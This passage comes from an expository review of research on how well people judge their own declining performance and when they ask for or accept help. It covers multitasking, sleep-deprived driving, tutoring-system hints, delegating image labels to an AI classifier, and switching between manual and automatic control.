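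If a general belief can give people the right direction, they might predict a decline fairly well before it starts. Finley, Benjamin and McCarley (2014) tested such predictions in *Metacognition of multitasking*. Participants tried to keep a mouse cursor inside a small target that moved erratically around a circular track. Separately, they practised an *n-back* task, in which they listened to a series of items and said whether each one matched the item one, two or three places earlier. They then got feedback on how well they had tracked the target on its own, predicted how well they would do with both tasks at once, and did both.

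In the first experiment, the 69 participants kept the cursor on target an average of 60.7% of the time in their last practice block, when tracking was their only task.

| Time on target while also doing | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 49.9% | 41.9% | 33.5% |
| Actual | 57.8% | 55.5% | 54.6% |

Most people correctly predicted that their performance would get worse, and that a harder second task would worsen it more. But they greatly overestimated the drop. Their time on target fell by about 3 points from the easiest version to the hardest, while they had expected it to fall by 16. A second experiment with 48 people gave nearly the same figures.

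So people sometimes underestimate how much they can cope with. An operator who reasoned like these participants would call the aid too early. Across people, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was near zero, as on the test track. Some of that may again be noise. The average losses were only 3 to 6 points, while the standard deviation of people's tracking scores was about 11 points, so losses may not have differed much from person to person, leaving little for anyone to predict.

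*Attention in our digital ecosystem* (2025), a review of research on using several media at once, reports widely varying findings, some more encouraging than the evidence above. In some studies, people were quite accurate at predicting how much multitasking would hinder them, or at judging afterwards how much it had.

### Short of sleep

A decline in performance from lack of sleep ought to be harder to notice than one from a phone call while driving. Lack of sleep builds up slowly, whereas a call starts at a definite moment, and most people have heard that phoning while driving is a bad idea.

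The best-known evidence comes from a sleep experiment with 48 healthy adults. Researchers randomly assigned people to eight, six or four hours in bed a night for two weeks, and kept another group awake for three days. In the six-hour and four-hour groups, performance on every test kept falling over the two weeks, until it was as bad as after one or two nights with no sleep. But people's ratings of their own sleepiness jumped at the start and then rose only slightly, and they did not differ significantly between the six-hour and four-hour groups.

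Those two groups should have performed quite differently. The researchers found that lapses of attention rose almost linearly with the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone who sleeps six hours a night is awake for 18, which adds about 2.2 hours to this total each day and 30 hours in two weeks. Someone who sleeps four hours adds about 58 hours in two weeks. The four-hour group had accumulated nearly twice as much extra time awake as the six-hour group but reported feeling much the same.

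The researchers concluded that people were largely unaware of their growing deficits. That may well be true, but the ratings alone don't show it, because participants rated how sleepy they felt, not how well they thought they were performing. A person could feel no sleepier than last week and still notice that they keep missing things.

Drivers who have missed one night's sleep seem much better at noticing that their driving is getting worse. In *Feeling sleepy?* (Anderson, Cai and colleagues, 2023), 16 night-shift workers drove for two hours on a closed track, once after a night of sleep and once after a night of work. Horrey, who worked on the phone studies, was also one of the researchers. A safety observer sat beside the driver with a second brake. Every 15 minutes the driver stopped briefly to rate their sleepiness from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (very sleepy, fighting sleep) and to report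 symptoms such as blurred vision.

Drivers had rated their sleepiness at 7 or higher before every near-crash in which the observer had to brake. The rating predicted a near-crash in the next 15 minutes with an AUC of 0.90 (chance is 0.5), and struggling to keep one's eyes open predicted it equally well (0.91). Part of this accuracy is easy to achieve, because 10 of the 11 quarter-hours with a near-crash came after a night shift. A driver who knew only whether they had been to bed would reach an AUC of about 0.72. The ratings did better than that, so the drivers were noticing something about how the drive itself was going.

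The drivers' ratings were much worse at predicting smaller errors. For lane departures, the AUC of the useful ratings was only 0.59 to 0.65. One question asked how often the driver had had difficulty keeping to the middle of the road. The answers predicted near-crashes well (0.88) but did not distinguish the quarter-hours with a lane departure from those without one. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the problem is more with lane departures as a measure than with the drivers' judgement, because people cross lane markings for many reasons unrelated to sleepiness. The ratings did predict moderate drowsiness as measured from eyelid movements, which drowsiness detectors in cars can also use.

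People are better at judging how sleepy they are than how sleepiness affects their driving. In Reyner and Horne's *Falling asleep whilst driving* (1998), 28 people who were short of sleep drove a dull simulated road for two hours in the afternoon. They knew they were sleepy well before their worst lane drifts, and were usually fighting sleep by the time these happened. In another simulator study, *Awareness of sleepiness when driving*, Horne and Baulk found that how sleepy people felt correlated closely with signs of sleepiness in their brain activity. Cai, Manousakis and colleagues (2021) pooled the research in *I think I'm sleepy, therefore I am* and found that felt sleepiness correlated at about 0.7 with bodily signs of drowsiness, but at only 0.46 with how well people kept their place in the lane.

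The driving studies and the two-week experiment are largely consistent. In most of the driving studies, people went from rested to very tired within a day, and their ratings rose as they tired. In the two-week experiment, the ratings also rose at first. They stopped reflecting the decline in performance only later, when people were comparing one tired week with another.

Few of these studies asked drivers to rate their own driving as well as their sleepiness, but Nguyen, Dunbar and colleagues (2025) did in *Poorer objective but not subjective driving performance*. They kept 32 people awake for 29 hours and had them do five one-hour simulated drives, the last beginning after 25 hours awake. Every ten minutes, the drivers rated their driving since the last prompt from 1 (excellent) to 9 (terrible). The researchers then used steering and crash data to sort them into 16 whose driving got much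 worse without sleep and 16 whose driving hardly changed.

Each driver's ratings followed their own steering quite well. In the fourth drive, which began after 19 hours awake, changes in a driver's rating accounted for 63% of the changes in their steering on average. The ratings were less reliable for comparing drivers. In the first four drives, the resistant and vulnerable groups rated themselves about the same. But when they rated their driving as 5, or "okay", the resistant drivers were wandering about 32 cm from their usual line and the vulnerable drivers about 77 cm. In an earlier study on the same simulator, people who were short of sleep and had also been drinking wandered 40 to 45 cm.

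Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the vulnerable drivers may underrate their impairment, or that each driver may be accurately rating themselves against their own best. If two drivers each spread a nine-point scale over their own range of steering performance, each point will represent more centimetres for the driver with the wider range. Because the researchers sorted drivers by how much their steering worsened, some difference of this kind was bound to appear. The difference is still dangerous if drivers use "okay" as the signal to carry on.

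Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, found a similar split in tasks other than driving. They kept half of 182 people awake for a night, then gave everyone five short phone tests three times the next day, with a self-rating after each test. The sleep-deprived group did worse on most of the tests and rated themselves lower. Only 51% of their ratings were at or above the overall median, against 68% in the rested group. But individuals in both groups were little better than chance at judging which side of the median their performance fell on. Sleep loss barely reduced this accuracy, mostly because it was so low even in the rested group, who were right 59% of the time, compared with 55% for the sleep-deprived.

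That test is harsh, because nobody asked the participants to compare themselves with others, and one person may give a 7 out of 9 where another would give a 5 for the same performance. A group can lower its ratings by the right amount even if no individual in it could say how they compare with the rest.

### Why people miss the decline

One explanation is that monitoring one's own performance takes attention, which the second task uses up. The simulator results fit this, since the drivers whose memory of their errors didn't match their actual errors were the ones on the phone. *Multitasking costs on metacognition in a triple-task paradigm* describes a more direct test. Participants tracked a target, told visual stimuli apart and did an auditory 2-back task, either one at a time or all at once, and rated their own performance about every 15 seconds. They were less aware of how well they were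 doing when they did the tasks together.

If this is right, operators who have to press a button to call the aid will be worst at noticing that their performance is slipping when they have the most to do. It may also mean that studies of sleepy drivers overestimate how well people notice their own sleepiness. Anderson and colleagues had their drivers stop every 15 minutes to think about how they felt, which nobody asks people to do when they drive home from a real night shift.

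Drivers in the second track study thought the guessing game was the better of the two tasks, presumably because they enjoyed it and took that as a sign that things were going well. Lack of attention cannot explain this error, because drivers who had merely stopped watching themselves should have given vague ratings or rated both tasks the same. Sundelin and colleagues describe how people in general judge their performance by cues such as ease, and assume they did a task badly if it felt like hard work. That assumption is often right after a bad night's sleep, since everything is harder and most things do go worse.

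But how impaired people feel doesn't always match how impaired they are. In an experiment reported in *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, sleep-deprived drivers' sense of their impairment tracked their measured impairment until they drank coffee. After the coffee they felt less impaired but drove worse, and a driver with an automated aid might have dismissed it at that point.

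People also rely on what they already believe. Finley and colleagues' participants had never tried the two tasks together, so they had to base their predictions almost entirely on belief. They predicted the direction of the effect correctly but greatly overestimated its size. Beliefs about oneself are less reliable than beliefs about phones or sleep. In *Who Multi-Tasks and Why?*, Sanbonmatsu and colleagues (2013) point out that people ought to multitask when they are good at it, but argue that much of what drives them to do it has little to do with skill. Their participants tended to overestimate their ability to multitask, and how good they thought they were was largely unrelated to how good they actually were.

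The last explanation is that people get too little feedback. On the test track, drivers using the hand-held phone began to brake 0.08 seconds later than usual. At 30 miles an hour, the car travels about a metre further in that time, but the driver won't notice unless something is in the way. In ordinary traffic, a distracted driver can go for years without learning that they brake late.

Missing feedback can't fully explain drivers' poor estimates, however. At every clock on the track, drivers could see whether the hand was in the green or in the red, yet their estimates of their losses at the clocks were hardly better than their estimates for braking. The clocks did not show a total. With the hand-held phone, the average driver had about five extra misses out of 45, spread over a quarter of an hour. To notice that, a driver would have had to count the misses, remember the count from another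 block, and do both while adding up numbers for money.

To judge whether they have got worse, people have to remember how they were before. The ratings in the two-week sleep experiment may have levelled off because, after ten short nights, people judging whether they felt worse than usual were comparing today with yesterday, when they were nearly as tired. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it would fit the initial jump in the ratings and the long flat stretch after it.

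### How much does an operator need to know?

People in these studies usually know that they are doing worse. Drivers on the phone rated themselves as less safe, sleep-deprived people gave themselves lower ratings, and Finley and colleagues' participants expected their performance to drop. But they mostly don't know how much worse they are, and the decision to ask for help usually depends on that. Suppose an operator normally gets 85% of aircraft right and has a free aid that gets 75% right. The operator should carry on after slipping to 80% but hand over after slipping to 70%, and can't choose between the two knowing only that their performance has dropped.

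Sometimes operators need to know only that they are getting worse, not by how much. If the operator and the aid were equally good to begin with, any decline in the operator makes the aid the better choice. Knowing only this is also enough when asking for help is a small inconvenience compared with the mistake it might prevent. Anderson and colleagues found cut-offs on some of their rating scales that would have warned of every near-crash, but would also have given false alarms in 23% to 36% of the 15-minute periods without one. Over the roughly 200 uneventful periods in the study, that comes to between 45 and 70 needless stops. Most people would accept that to avoid a crash, but an air-defence operator who called for help that often over a few mislabelled aircraft might soon stop calling.

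People also reach a fixed cut-off at different levels of actual performance. If Nguyen and colleagues' drivers had all called on an aid when they rated their driving at 5, the resistant ones would have got help while they were still steering reasonably well, and the vulnerable ones only when they were wandering more than twice as far. Since each driver's ratings followed their own steering fairly closely, a cut-off fitted to the individual might do much better, but setting it would require first measuring how badly that person was driving when they said "okay".

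People may not change what they do even when they have good information about what lies ahead. On another test track, 20 drivers who knew which stretches were difficult could do small jobs, such as reading an email or making a short call, at any time before a deadline. They did not save the jobs for the easy stretches. Some trials began with the car parked on the shoulder, where the drivers could have finished the job safely. In 60% of these trials they pulled out before starting the job, and in another 25% they started it but pulled out before finishing. They may have misjudged how well they could do the job while driving, or they may have known it would be harder and thought the risk was worth taking.

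## Do people ask for help when they need it?

The distracted and sleepy drivers had nobody to take over the driving, so those experiments could not show whether people who sense trouble ask for help. Schools offer better evidence, because many use tutoring software that has a hint button and logs every click. *Limitations of Student Control* (2000), by Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger, analysed the logs of a geometry tutor that students used at school. Students worked through each problem in steps, some of which required a number, such as the size of an angle. They could ask for a hint at any step, and further clicks made the hint more specific until it gave the answer. They could also open a glossary without penalty.

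After three errors on a numeric step, students asked for a hint only 34% of the time. They used the glossary on 2.7% of numeric steps. When they asked for hints, they usually clicked through to the answer.

A student on a fourth attempt knows that the first three were wrong, so we can't conclude that the students didn't realise they needed help. If they misjudged anything, it was their chance of getting the next attempt right. Some were probably sensible to carry on, for instance after a slip in arithmetic, and the 34% does not separate them from students who were lost.

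Students also had a reason to avoid hints, because asking for one lowered the tutor's estimate of their skill. *Help Avoidance*, by Almeda, Baker and Corbett, explains how this works in tutors of the same family. The software treats a request for help like a wrong answer, as a sign that the student doesn't know the skill. It shows its estimate as a bar that teachers and classmates can also see. So a student with a 40% chance of getting a step right does better to guess, because a guess might raise the bar and a request will usually lower it.

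However, only a student's first action on a step affects the bar, so asking for a hint after three errors doesn't lower it. If the geometry tutor kept score the same way, the penalty gave students a reason not to ask at the start of a step, but not after those errors, when Aleven and Koedinger found that they still weren't asking. Some students may have misunderstood the scoring. In interviews that Almeda and colleagues cite, some thought every further hint would lower the bar. But fear of lowering the bar can't explain why students ignored the glossary, which had no penalty. Perhaps they thought looking up a rule was too much work when it might not give them the answer.

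### What counts as needing help

To judge whether a student should have asked for help, researchers need a measure of need that doesn't depend on whether the student asked. Almeda and colleagues use the tutor's estimate of the chance that the student knows a skill. If that estimate is below a cut-off and the student gives a wrong answer without asking for help first, they count it as help avoidance. Earlier studies had put the cut-off anywhere from 60% to 95%. Almeda and colleagues tried cut-offs across the full range of probabilities, using data from 72 undergraduates on one module of a genetics tutor and 52 on another. At almost every cut-off, students who avoided help more tended to do worse on later tests. At a cut-off of 15%, for example, the correlation between help avoidance and scores on a test a week later was −0.57 in one module and −0.25 in the other.

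Some of this correlation follows from how avoidance is defined. A step counts as avoidance only if the answer is wrong, so weaker students will have more such steps than stronger classmates who ask for help just as rarely. The timing also makes the 34% less worrying, because avoiding help went with poorer learning mainly on the first attempt at a step. By the third attempt the relationship had generally weakened, and in one module it had turned positive for two of the three tests. Almeda and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Roll and others in which avoiding help sometimes went with better learning, even on steps where students knew little.

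Still, the basic pattern extends beyond one geometry class. *The Impact of Looking Further Ahead* (2021) reports that most students using a logic tutor do not ask for hints, although they often have difficulty and the hint button is always available. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020) classifies the steps where logic students need help separately from whether they ask, so it is possible to count the times they needed help but didn't ask for it. The students who most need help may be the least likely to ask. In a 1999 study by Wood and Wood, cited by Almeda and colleagues, students who already knew more were more likely to ask for help after an error.

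A student who struggles with a step alone may get it wrong and still learn from it. An operator labelling aircraft has to get the labels right, so experiments that pay people for right answers are closer to the operator's situation than studies of students are.

### Handing images to an AI

In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) had people and an image classifier share the job of labeling 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects from a public database. For each photograph, participants chose from ten labels, each illustrated with 13 example pictures. The researchers recruited 449 online workers and paid them 50 cents plus 5 cents for each right answer.

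One group of 149 people worked alone. Another 154 could also press a button to hand an image to the AI. They knew how accurate the AI was overall but never saw its answers to the images they handed over. They earned 5 cents for each right answer, whether it was their own or the AI's.

The researchers also tested what would happen if the AI did the delegating. The remaining 146 people labelled all 100 images without help, and the researchers calculated the team's result afterwards. The AI gives each answer a score that works as an estimate of its chance of being right. The researchers used the AI's answer when this score was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and the person's answer when it was lower.

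| Who labelled the images | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could hand images to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that handed images to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible split between the two | 89.9% |

People with a delegate button scored 2.4 points higher than people working alone, a difference that could easily be chance, and they scored lower than they would have by handing every image to the AI. When the AI delegated instead, the team scored at least 10 points higher than either the AI or the person alone. Only 3 of the 146 pairs scored lower than the AI alone, so delegation by the AI helped even when the person was not very good at the task.

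People could have gained more from delegating than the AI could. The AI got 23 images wrong, and the best possible split scores 12.9 points more than the AI alone, so the average person was right on about 13 of those 23. People alone got about 28 wrong, and the AI was right on about 18 of those. By delegating, the AI gained 10 of the 13 points available to it, while people gained about 2 of 18.

The AI succeeded because its scores were good in both ways that matter for delegation. They averaged 76.9%, almost exactly its real accuracy, and they were low on many of the images it got wrong. The threshold did not need to be precise, because any value from 65% to 81% would have produced a team accuracy above 84%.

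People seem to delegate sensibly when images are easy and almost at random when they are hard. Fügener and colleagues measured an image's difficulty by how many people working alone labeled it correctly. Among the 59 images that at least 70% of people got right, participants handed the image to the AI about 18% of the time at the harder end and about 2% at the easier end. Among the 41 harder images, the rate stayed at about 18% no matter how hard the image was.

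### Misjudgement or dislike of algorithms?

People might delegate badly for at least three reasons. They may not know which images they will get wrong, they may not have a good rule for delegating, or they may not want to use the AI. Researchers call this reluctance *algorithm aversion* and have often blamed it when people reject good automated advice.

Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment with 453 people to separate these explanations. Everyone now rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. The researchers advised another group to keep only the images they rated 4 and delegate the rest. In the last group, the computer applied this rule automatically.

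| | Images handed over | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

With the advice, people handed over more than twice as many images as without it, and about as many as under the enforced rule, which suggests that they didn't dislike the AI. Even without advice, they handed over the images they felt less sure about. People therefore seemed willing to delegate, and did so consistently, but neither the advice nor the enforced rule took the team clearly above the AI's own 77%.

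The group without advice failed partly because they delegated too few images. If they were about as accurate as the people in the first experiment, their score would have risen to only about 80% even if every image they handed over was one they would have got wrong. People who hand over a third of the images can include all their likely mistakes, and could come close to the best possible score of 89.9%. Once the advice had corrected how many images people delegated, most of the remaining gap must have come from choosing the wrong ones.

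This happened because people could tell easy images from hard ones but couldn't tell hard images from very hard ones. In the group without advice, the average certainty rating was about 2.8 for an image that 20% of people could label, about 2.9 for one that 60% could label, and 3.9 for images that everyone got right.

People in the same group had a good deal of insight into when they were likely to be right. When they kept an image, they were right 43% of the time at certainty 1, 52% at 2, 68% at 3 and 87% at 4. So Fügener and colleagues put it too strongly when they conclude that people lack "metaknowledge", meaning knowledge of what they know. But people also felt certain about many images they got wrong. If they keep two thirds of the images and are wrong on 13% of those, then in every 100 images they make about nine mistakes that the AI has no chance to correct. Some of the hard images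 may have been misleading rather than obscure, like a dog that looks exactly like the wrong breed, and a rule based on certainty can't catch those.

The case against algorithm aversion also has gaps. Paid workers who receive advice from the person paying them may follow it whether or not they like the AI. Under the enforced rule, where a rating below 4 sent the image to the AI, people also rated themselves as more certain. For an image that half of people could label, their average certainty was about 3.2, compared with 2.8 in the group without advice. The researchers suggest that some participants may have overstated their certainty to keep the AI from taking over. If so, they were somewhat reluctant to delegate, but this showed only when delegation was enforced.

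The results of a third experiment are harder to explain by people's misjudgment of single images alone. In 2021 the researchers repeated the delegation task with 289 people and showed half of them, after every image, their own answer, the AI's answer and the right one. This feedback made almost no difference. People who received it scored 54.4% and handed over 12.4% of the images to the AI, compared with 53.4% and 12.0% for those who didn't. In both groups, half the participants handed over no more than one image in 100.

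These participants were far less accurate than those in 2018, which the researchers attributed to careless work during the pandemic. But the AI would still have got 77% of these images right. The average participant could have gained more than 20 points, and earned over a dollar more, by handing all 100 images to the AI. To do this, they only had to notice that the AI was right more often than they were, without knowing which images were hard. Those who received feedback could see the AI doing better as they worked.

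The AI was still the better delegator in a fourth experiment with blurrier images, where its accuracy fell to 54% and people working alone scored 48%. People with a delegate button used it on 7.6% of images and reached 51%. When the researchers again simulated delegation by the AI, the team reached about 63% at the best threshold. But no one actually received images from the AI in any of these simulations. People who spend an hour on only the images that are difficult for the AI might tire, or might enjoy the challenge and do better.

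### Requests follow confidence

People make similar choices when the help is a suggestion they can ignore. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people in the United States to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before each plan, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7. They could then click a button to see advice the researchers had generated with GPT-4. The best plan for each event won $10.

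Participants asked for advice on 81% of events. Of the 200 participants, 126 asked every time and only 16 never did. This rate is much higher than the 13% of images that people handed over, but the choice was also easier because participants could ignore the advice, while handing over an image was final. The advice also saved typing. More than half the time when participants asked, they submitted a plan very similar to the advice, much as the geometry students clicked through to the answer.

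The odds that a participant asked for help fell to less than a fifth when their self-confidence was one standard deviation higher, and rose about fivefold when their confidence in the AI was one standard deviation higher. These effects are almost equal and opposite, as they would be if people followed the rule for delegation by comparing the AI's chances of success with their own.

But self-confidence did little to predict who needed help. People who declined the advice covered 27% of the steps in a model plan, compared with 55% for those who asked for it. Among those who declined, more confident people had slightly more complete plans, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The scoring may exaggerate how much declining hurt people's plans, since GPT-4 both wrote the advice and marked the plans. Declining also had an advantage, because the researchers had secretly removed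 an important step from the advice. That step appeared in 30% of the plans written without the advice and 15% of those written with it.

Since people chose whether to ask, this study cannot separate the effects of the advice from differences between the people who wanted it and those who did not. In a second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice on the middle two of four events or to receive none. They concluded that advice raised people's confidence in the AI and themselves. The evidence that it raised confidence in the AI is clear, but average self-confidence after the task was the same in both groups. Their claim that self-confidence rose rests on a weaker link between ratings before and after the task among people who got advice than among those who got none.

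Before the fourth event, which everyone planned alone, people who had received advice were no more or less confident than the others. This matters because people might ask for help less often if advice made them more sure of themselves in general. But the study was short, with advice on only two quite different events, so it is weak evidence about someone who uses an assistant every day.

The best way to find out whether confidence itself drives requests for help is to change people's confidence without changing anything else. Neither study did this, but *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, published in 2018, did. Participants judged whether a set of coloured shapes was on average more red or more blue. In one version, the average was close to the midpoint between red and blue. In the other, the colours varied a lot. The researchers balanced the two versions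 so that people were equally accurate on both, but people felt less confident when the colours varied. They also asked for more information in that version, although they needed it no more than in the other.

In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* (Desender, Murphy and colleagues, 2019), people earned 5 points for a right answer, lost 5 for a wrong one, and could give up 1 point for a second, easier look at the shapes. Changing a wrong answer to a right one was worth 10 points, so a second look raised the expected score only if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. People again asked for a second look more often when they were less confident, beyond what their accuracy could explain. This time the researchers did not manage to match the two versions, and the analysis covered only 15 people, so the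 earlier study is better evidence that confidence matters separately from accuracy.

The same thing can happen with more familiar problems. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, Hong, Son and Kim (2026) had 86 students diagnose imaginary patients from a list of symptoms. Some students first spent five minutes with a sheet of diseases and their symptoms, then had to give it back. Others could keep the sheet throughout, and the rest never saw it. After each diagnosis, students could ask for more symptoms without penalty.

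At the first opportunity, students who had read the sheet for five minutes asked for more symptoms in 42% of cases, compared with 60% in each of the other groups. They were no more accurate than the others, but they were more overconfident. At that stage they overestimated their accuracy by 28 percentage points, compared with 16 for students who had never seen the sheet. Reading it briefly had made them feel less need for help, although they needed it as much as the other students did.

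In this experiment, though, students who didn't ask for extra symptoms were no worse off, because the symptoms did not reliably improve anyone's accuracy, even in an earlier round where everybody received them. Hong and colleagues show that inflated confidence is associated with fewer requests, but not that it leads to worse diagnoses.

People can follow the reasonable rule of seeking help when they feel unsure, even when their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* describes a study in which French participants judged whether news headlines on contentious topics were true. Their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, but they were still more willing to pay a small fee to see evidence about a headline when they were less confident.

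### Cost, pride and distrust

Suppose an operator mislabels an aircraft without asking an aid that was more likely to be right. To find out whether the operator misjudged their own accuracy or the aid's, an experimenter has to ask for estimates of both before the aid becomes available. If the operator estimates 85% for themselves and 75% for the aid, not asking follows from those beliefs, and the experimenter can check them against the operator's and the aid's past accuracy. If the operator estimates 60% for themselves and 75% for the aid but still doesn't ask, something other than misjudgement must explain the choice. The experimenter can look for the cause by changing one feature of the situation at a time and checking that the estimates stay the same.

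Researchers can test whether a penalty discourages people from asking for help by changing its size. If people ask for fewer hints when each one loses them a point, but their estimates of their own accuracy don't change, the penalty explains the fall. Changing the reward for right answers is a less clean test, because it may also make people think harder about whether they know the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) gave participants access to an AI whose advice was wrong by design. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people sought and followed the advice less and answered more accurately. So higher stakes don't always make people ask for more help, and in this case they were right to ask for less. They may have doubted the AI more or thought harder about what they knew themselves,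 and the number of requests alone can't show which.

Pride is easier to isolate, because an experimenter can change who is watching without changing the task. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to sort images. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. A personnel specialist would help decide who got a second job at double the pay. The specialist would see only the final accuracy of some workers, but for others would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

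Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when they could do so privately, and in 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Being watched also lowered their final accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%. Greater skill does not explain why watched workers switched less, since the accuracy of their first answers did not change and they were no better at choosing when to switch. They also had no obvious financial reason to switch less, since they knew the specialist had been told to judge them on their expected accuracy at the same job with the same AI.

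Almog let workers choose a quality to highlight in their public feedback. Those whose feedback would also reveal their use of the AI were more than twice as likely to choose confidence in their own judgement. They had some reason to worry about how using the AI would look. Some of them later rated other workers, and their own pay depended on picking an accurate one. They marked people down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI than for one wrong answer. A companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), found that people used the AI less even when appearances could not affect their money or reputation.

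These workers saw the recommendation whether they wanted it or not, so the experiment is about accepting help rather than asking for it. But asking for help is usually at least as visible to others. Almeda and colleagues describe earlier research in which students who wanted to look competent said they were more likely to avoid asking for help. Such students have good reason to keep guessing if asking for help lowers a skill bar that the class can see.

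An operator who distrusts an aid may underestimate it, which is a mistake about *a* in the rule for delegation, or may know how good it is and still not want to use it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) measured people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy on grammar, travel and image questions. Those who thought it more accurate were much more likely to delegate to it, especially on grammar. People who trusted automation more in general also delegated more. To separate the two kinds of distrust, an experimenter can show people the aid's record and check that they believe it. If they then delegate according to the rule, they had only underestimated the aid.

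Fügener and colleagues told participants how accurate the AI was, so the participants probably didn't delegate so little because they were unaware of its record. But the researchers did not vary who could see the delegation, and online workers depend on good reviews. Some may have feared that a client would not want to pay them for pressing the same button 100 times. That might explain why so many people in the third experiment delegated almost nothing, even though they could see the AI's better answers. Almog's method would test this by telling half the participants that nobody will ever see how often they delegate, then checking whether they delegate more than the others.

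## Do people refuse or switch off an aid at the right time?

People who hand photographs to an aid one at a time can choose again with each photograph, but an autopilot stays on until somebody switches it off. People can mistakenly refuse an aid like this or switch it off when it would do better than they would, or leave it on when they would do better alone. To avoid both mistakes, they have to compare the performance they see now with the performance they would get if they switched, which they can't see.

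Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned this problem into a mathematical model. Their imaginary operator has one belief about how capable the automation is and another about how capable they are by hand, and updates both step by step. While the operator can see how well a mode of control is working, the belief about it moves towards the truth:

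new belief = old belief + *b*₁ × (true capability − old belief)

When the operator can't see this, the belief slides back to where it started:

new belief = old belief + *b*₀ × (initial belief − old belief)

Here *b*₁ stands for how clearly the display shows capability, and *b*₀ for how strongly the operator falls back on a first impression. People can judge some aids without relying on them. For example, an air traffic controller can see how well the radar is working while ignoring what it shows. Other aids, such as a photocopier's sorting function, have to be used before anyone can judge them. Similarly, operators usually can't see how well they would do the task themselves while the aid is doing it.

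Suppose an operator starts out believing that they label 85% of aircraft correctly, when they really label 70% correctly and the aid labels 75%. After working alone for a while, they believe they get 72% right, so they turn on the aid. If *b*₀ is 0.1, their belief then climbs to 73.3%, 74.5% and 75.5%. After these three steps they think they are better than the aid and have a reason to switch it off, although their ability hasn't changed. An operator who starts out believing 60% but really gets 80% right never takes the job back, because their belief keeps sinking toward 60% while the aid runs.

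Gao and Lee's full model responds more slowly than this, because beliefs change trust and self-confidence gradually and the operator changes mode only when the preference for one mode over the other passes a threshold. The return to a first impression is also an assumption, and a real operator might instead keep believing the last thing they learned.

The same equations apply when somebody refuses an aid. A person who never switches it on gets no evidence that it is better than they thought, so unjustified refusal can last as long as unjustified reliance.

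### Staying in manual control

The classic experiments on choosing between automatic and manual control used a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes one in which participants ran two pumps and a heater and could set each to automatic or manual. They did 10 practice trials and 50 experimental ones over three days, and on trials 26 and 40 a pump stopped responding accurately. John Lee ran four experiments with the plant for his doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). Participants rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. A fault affected their trust over several trials.

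Trust alone did not explain how much operators used the three automatic controllers. Lee predicted each operator's use from trust, self-confidence and the operator's standing preference for manual or automatic control. The predictions accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use. In a 1994 article, Lee and Moray reported that people tended towards manual control when their self-confidence exceeded their trust, and towards automatic control otherwise. This is close to the rule for delegation, with self-confidence in place of *p* and trust in place of *a*.

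So operators seem to make roughly the right comparison, using whatever beliefs they have. But the high percentages include the effect of standing preferences, so they don't show how much trust and self-confidence explain by themselves. In another of the experiments, Lee found that these preferences matched people's general attitudes to automation. Two operators with the same ratings could therefore make different choices because one liked automation more.

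*Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992), a conference paper on the same kind of plant, describes a more serious failure. It looks at what operators did before severe accidents. When a disturbance damaged their ability to control the plant by hand, very few switched to automatic control. The rest carried on manually, even when this led to a catastrophic failure. When a fault made automatic control impossible, operators did switch to manual.

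Engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so the effort of switching can't explain this. Lee and Moray concluded that operators were biased towards persisting with manual control. But the two situations aren't quite comparable, because an operator whose automatic controller cannot work at all has little choice but to take over, whereas one struggling by hand can still hope that the next adjustment will fix things. Operators in trouble may also doubt that an automatic controller can rescue the plant. Even so, these operators kept controlling the plant by hand despite plenty of evidence that it was going badly.

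*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports that automation failures lower people's trust much more than successes raise it. An operator who switches off an aid after one bad mistake may be giving up one that still performs better than they do, and once it is off, they can't see it perform well again.

### Does overconfidence make people refuse good advice?

If people weigh their self-confidence against their trust in an aid, those who overrate themselves should turn down help that would have improved their results. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 249 online workers and difficult logic questions. Each question had a paragraph to read and four possible answers. Participants chose an answer, saw an AI's choice and could then change theirs. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right on four of the six questions in each batch. After each batch, participants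 estimated how many of their final answers were right.

| First batch of six questions | Underrated themselves | Judged correctly | Overrated themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Took the AI's right answer over their own wrong one | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

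The 101 people who overrated themselves switched to the AI's answer much less often than the others and scored much worse. They would have scored 67% by always copying the AI. He et al. conclude that overestimating oneself leads to relying too little on the AI.

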